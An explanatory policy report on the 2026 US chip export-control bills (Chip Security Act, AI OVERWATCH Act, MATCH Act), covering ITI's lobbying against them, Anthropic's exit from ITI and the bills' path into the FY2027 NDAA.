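According to the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*, defendants in the prosecutions allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. An inspector who counts boxes and reads labels might miss this. A check using a timed signal would be harder to fool, because a dummy server could not produce a real chip's signed reply. The senators behind the bill concede in a letter published by the Office of Senator Cotton that "no tool is foolproof".

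On government control, supporters cite a clause that House drafters added in July 2025, before Oxman wrote. Under that clause, in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside a set area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms, but that overstates the clause, which does not stop Commerce from requiring them under some other power.

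The same group says that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem to report. But the original bill and the later drafts also allow Commerce to verify locations itself and to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Commerce might never use these powers, but the text does give foreign customers reason to worry about American oversight.

The bill could also help American chip companies commercially, because American officials who can check where chips are may approve more exports to countries where they now fear diversion. The original text directed Commerce to recommend such relaxations to Congress, but did not guarantee any. Six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology made a similar case in a letter to congressional leaders in June 2026, NBC News reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains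 industry support* (Perlo, 2026). They argued that the bill would make American chip companies more competitive, partly by giving those companies' customers more assurance. The six companies could win business from a tracking mandate, so they have as clear an interest in the bill as the chipmakers have in stopping it.

### Would foreign buyers turn away?

ITI has shown that some foreign governments distrust American technology, but not that a location check would reduce chip sales. Oxman's letter referred to "strong indications" without identifying them. In March 2026, Flynn pointed to countries that were replacing American software with open-source alternatives, banning some of it from government use, or telling American vendors not to bid for contracts. In June, he cited a European Union proposal to assess dependence on foreign cloud services and attributed the proposal to fears of an American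 "kill switch". He called foreign concerns about the security and privacy of American technology "unfounded", though customers can still act on them.

These examples all concern software, cloud services or public contracts, and none involves a buyer that refused an American AI chip because someone could verify its location. Software is also easier to replace than the most powerful AI chips. A government can often switch to an open-source program, but a buyer that wants those chips has hardly any choice outside the United States.

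There is better evidence that China would use the issue in its messaging. In August 2025 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms* (Durdu, 2025), a commentary that linked the bill to allegations that Nvidia's H20 chips might contain backdoors. This supports Oxman's prediction about Chinese marketing, but it does not show that the marketing works. China also did not need a law to make the accusation, since no American statute required tracking in the H20. A mandate would give the accusation some basis, which might make it more persuasive to third countries.

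Huizenga's June 2026 text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), addresses some of ITI's objections. Commerce would first have to assess the available mechanisms, consult industry and report to Congress within 210 days, which resembles the study Oxman had requested. It would also have to compare American chips with foreign ones every year. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put an "undue burden" on American competitiveness, but only if it also found that they were inconsistent with national security and that its other powers had not dealt with the foreign competition. It would have to send Congress a quantitative analysis at least 30 days before issuing a waiver. The text drops workload verification from the list of measures to examine and rules out any reading that would require physical changes to a chip's hardware.

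A waiver would help only after Commerce had evidence of harm, and by then some customers might have signed long contracts with Huawei. That risk depends on how many good chips Huawei can export, and its limited output currently makes it hard for many customers to switch. Customers' reactions to voluntary location checks would be a better guide than software bans, but neither ITI nor the bill's supporters have cited any such reactions. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, when its supporters were trying to attach it to the NDAA for fiscal year 2027.

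## Why did ITI ask Congress to drop three chip bills in 2026, and why did Anthropic leave?

ITI wanted Congress to drop the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act because it believed they would weaken American companies in global markets. It made the request on 3 September 2026, in a letter to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which write the NDAA. Anthropic supported all three bills and left ITI because the group tried to block them.

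### How the bills reached the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 on 26 March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports both bills. On 22 April the committee took up a revised text of the MATCH Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026), which it also approved with substantial support from both parties.

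Supporters then sought to add the three bills to the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. On 17 June more than 20 national security figures asked Congress to include them, in a letter announced by FDD Action (2026). A month later all three were on course to be included in the Senate managers' amendment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reposted by Senator Banks's office. A managers' amendment is a bundle of changes that the senators in charge of a bill negotiate beforehand and offer together, so a measure inside it usually avoids a separate vote.

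ITI sent its letter during the Senate's summer recess, while the NDAA awaited floor action. Curi reported that ITI argued the bills would hurt American dominance in global markets. A spokesperson said the letter showed "widespread support" for ITI's position among technology companies and other businesses, which suggests that other organisations had joined the letter.

### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

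The AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on chip sales into law and let Congress block some sales that remain legal. It sorts chips mainly by processing performance and memory bandwidth. Khawam describes how the 21 January version would treat sales to a "country of concern", a group that includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

| Chip | What the Commerce Department would have to do |
|---|---|
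| H200-class chips already on the market at the start of 2026 | Notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence, or 60 days during the summer recess |
| Chips with H200-class processing performance first marketed after 1 January 2026 | Refuse the licence |
| More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell models | Refuse the licence |

The rule for new chips is meant to prevent a repeat of the H800 and the H20. Under the bill, Nvidia could not design a new H200-class chip for China and then ask for a licence.

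During the notice period, Congress could stop a sale by passing a joint resolution. If the president vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. Congress has reviewed major arms sales this way since 1976. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against such sales, and none has blocked a sale.

The informal stage of arms-sale reviews has more effect. The State Department usually consults the committees for 20 to 40 days before it gives formal notice, and it generally waits if a committee's chair or senior minority member objects. If the Commerce Department did the same, a Chinese customer could wait well over a month for an answer.

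ITI's complaint about "an eternity" referred to an 18-month period. Curi calls this a review period, but the report from Banks's office that Curi's article links to describes it as the length of the ban on Blackwell-class chips, cut from two years. The congressional review lasts 30 days.

The ban could last longer than 18 months. In the January version, Commerce could not change the bill's technical thresholds until at least 24 months after the administration had sent Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead in AI. After that, a change would need approval from several agencies, consultation with Congress and a finding that it would not harm national security. The ban was therefore secure for about two years and could continue after that, which fits later reports that the shortened ban would run for "at least" 18 months.

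Under the bill, Nvidia would lose few current sales of Blackwell chips to China, because BIS already applies a presumption of denial to them. But it would also lose the chance that the president might permit those sales later, as Trump did with the H200. Khawam estimates that the bill's mandatory refusals would close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new generations of chips appear.

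The January version would also have cancelled existing licences for the chips it covers and frozen new ones until 14 days after Congress received the strategy. But it would have made some exports easier by letting American cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google send chips to their own data centres in most other countries without certain licences, if they met security and ownership standards. ITI wanted the bill removed, although it has long complained about slow licensing and its cloud members stood to gain something from this exemption.

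### Should Congress set chip limits in law?

In June, Flynn objected to fixing the details of export controls in statute. He said that if companies came to expect Congress to regulate particular technologies, BIS would be weaker and exporters would face more uncertainty. His objection applies especially to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write numerical thresholds into law.

The history of the controls gives this argument some support. If Congress had written the October 2022 limits into law and barred BIS from changing them, it would have had to pass another law to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the H800. The AI OVERWATCH Act's rule for new chips addresses that gap, but companies may find other gaps. Congress could reduce the risk by letting BIS tighten the limits at any time and restricting only its power to loosen them.

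Nvidia has recently introduced a new generation of AI chips about once a year, so a chip banned for eighteen months could be out of date before the ban ended. But that alone would not win customers for Huawei while its output stays limited.

The supporters mainly argue that rules an administration can loosen at will do not last. Exporters and their customers had to adjust each time the Trump administration changed its policy on the H20 and the H200. Flynn told senators that companies need "clarity and certainty" to sign contracts and invest, but a fixed statutory limit could offer more of both than a policy that changes several times a year. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, Oren Cass of American Compass warned companies and policymakers more broadly not to "sell off the advantage for short-term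 profit".

The cut from two years to 18 months matters to this argument because it could leave the Trump administration time to change the policy. If the bill became law around the end of 2026 and the ban took effect immediately, a two-year ban would last almost until Trump's term ends in January 2029. An 18-month ban would end in mid-2028, about half a year before then.

Some opponents fear that Congress would be too slow. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Say no to veto* (2026) warned that the bill would add "legislative gridlock" to an already complex system. But a deadlocked Congress could not pass a resolution to block a sale, so the sale would go ahead. Gridlock is a bigger danger with the fixed thresholds, because Congress might fail to correct a bad one.

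### The MATCH Act and pressure on allies

The MATCH Act would give allied governments a deadline to restrict chipmaking equipment as the United States does. Under a June 2026 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2026), an ally would have to restrict "chokepoint" equipment, apply a presumption of denial to supplies for important chip plants, and require a licence to service machines at those plants. American officials would report to Congress on their diplomatic efforts within 120 days of the bill becoming law.

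By December, the bill gave partner countries 150 days to align their controls, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It would restrict sales and servicing by ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. BIS can already apply its controls to companies like these without their governments' consent through the foreign direct product rule. An earlier version of the bill would have banned ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission.

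The deadline is short by past standards, since Japan took about six months to follow the first American controls and the Netherlands took about nine. The cost to allies could also be high, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

ITI's opposition to the MATCH Act at first seems inconsistent with what Flynn said in June. Flynn asked for plurilateral controls on equipment and said that the United States should ensure allied toolmakers "are not undermining U.S. economic security", which is the result the bill pursues. Supporters of the bill also use much the same evidence. The June coalition letter from FDD Action (2026) lists Chinese chip production "enabled by weak allied controls" among the threats to the American lead.

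Flynn asked for controls that allies adopt through negotiation, while the MATCH Act would back the negotiations with a threat, so ITI can consistently support Flynn's request and oppose the bill. Curi's report on the September letter includes no separate objection to the MATCH Act, but Flynn's testimony suggests a likely one. He warned that "broadly scoped and unilateral measures", adopted without enough consultation with industry and allies, could make American companies lose business and make controls less effective. If an ally missed the bill's deadline, American restrictions on its companies would be unilateral.

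The US has practical reasons to prefer an ally's consent. Dutch officials can inspect a Dutch exporter more easily than American officials can, and they may be less helpful if Washington has overruled their government. Foreign toolmakers could also replace American parts to escape US law, and American suppliers would then lose sales everywhere, not only in China.

But allies have had since 2023 to close the gap, and a deadline gives a reluctant government a reason to decide. The deadline may even make it easier for that government to deal with Beijing, because the government can blame Washington for a restriction it was willing to accept.

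### What Anthropic's departure shows about ITI's consensus

Curi reported on 8 September that Anthropic was leaving. ITI's spokesperson confirmed that the reason was the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership" that the three bills should not advance in the NDAA, and added that "our membership is aligned that these bills undermine the American tech stack."

The first statement is compatible with Anthropic's exit, because an association of about 80 companies can have a broad consensus even if one member disagrees. The second is harder to reconcile with the exit, unless "our membership" meant the companies that stayed. As recently as June, Flynn had cited a cybersecurity programme run by Anthropic as an example of what ITI's members were doing.

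A company that stays in ITI does not necessarily agree with the letter. Members also rely on the association for lobbying on taxes, trade and electricity, and may accept positions they dislike. Microsoft stayed after it endorsed the GAIN AI Act, which ITI had criticised. Google and OpenAI were still members when Anthropic left, but ITI's statement does not show how strongly either opposed the three bills, or whether any other company objected privately.

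Anthropic has long argued for tighter controls on national security grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in tighter controls because it competes with Chinese developers, while Nvidia has an interest in looser ones because it sells chips. These interests don't determine whether the bills are good policy, and both companies could sincerely believe their public arguments.

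Anthropic had also disagreed with other large AI companies before. It opposed OpenAI and Google over state AI safety legislation, and in July 2026 it was the only major company that did not directly sign a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its departure is therefore weak evidence of wider dissent among ITI's members, but it does mean that ITI no longer speaks for all the leading American AI developers on chip exports.

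### Support for the bills and the White House's position

Support for the bills crossed party lines. On 27 August 2026 three conservative groups, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, urged House Republican leaders to keep the bills in the final NDAA, Semafor reported. Their letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, called it "dangerous and shortsighted" to let adversaries buy the chips and tools they need. The groups also cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in support. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, backs all three bills.

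The White House's position was less clear, and reports of it changed over the year:

- In January, David Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the AI OVERWATCH Act an attack on presidential authority.
- In mid-July, the administration had not publicly stated its view of the three bills, according to the report from Banks's office.
- On 27 August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed them.
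- On 8 September, Curi reported that the bills had entered the Senate package after "White House technical assistance".

The last two reports do not necessarily conflict, because officials often help Congress draft a bill they dislike to limit the damage if it passes.

### Where the defence bill stood in early December 2026

By mid-October the full House had passed its NDAA. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares it with a Senate version that had passed only in committee.

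The politics changed in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came under scrutiny over his relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese agent. On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

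Nvidia, which had resisted tracking, also moved towards it. On 30 November it announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. The announcement weakens ITI's warning about the Chip Security Act, since Nvidia evidently thinks these customers will accept tracking. Nvidia may also have hoped to make a legal mandate look unnecessary.

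Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December. According to Faisal, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the NDAA, and Scott's was the last approval needed. Since ITI asked Congress to drop the bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act had also gained language against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

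Leaders planned to release the final text within days, but neither chamber had voted on it by 4 December. Trump could still veto the whole defence bill or seek changes first. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested he "may have no choice but to bargain". ITI's side could still get the bills removed late in the process, as opponents of the GAIN AI Act did with that bill in December 2025, but this time the leaders of both chambers had agreed to keep the chip bills in.
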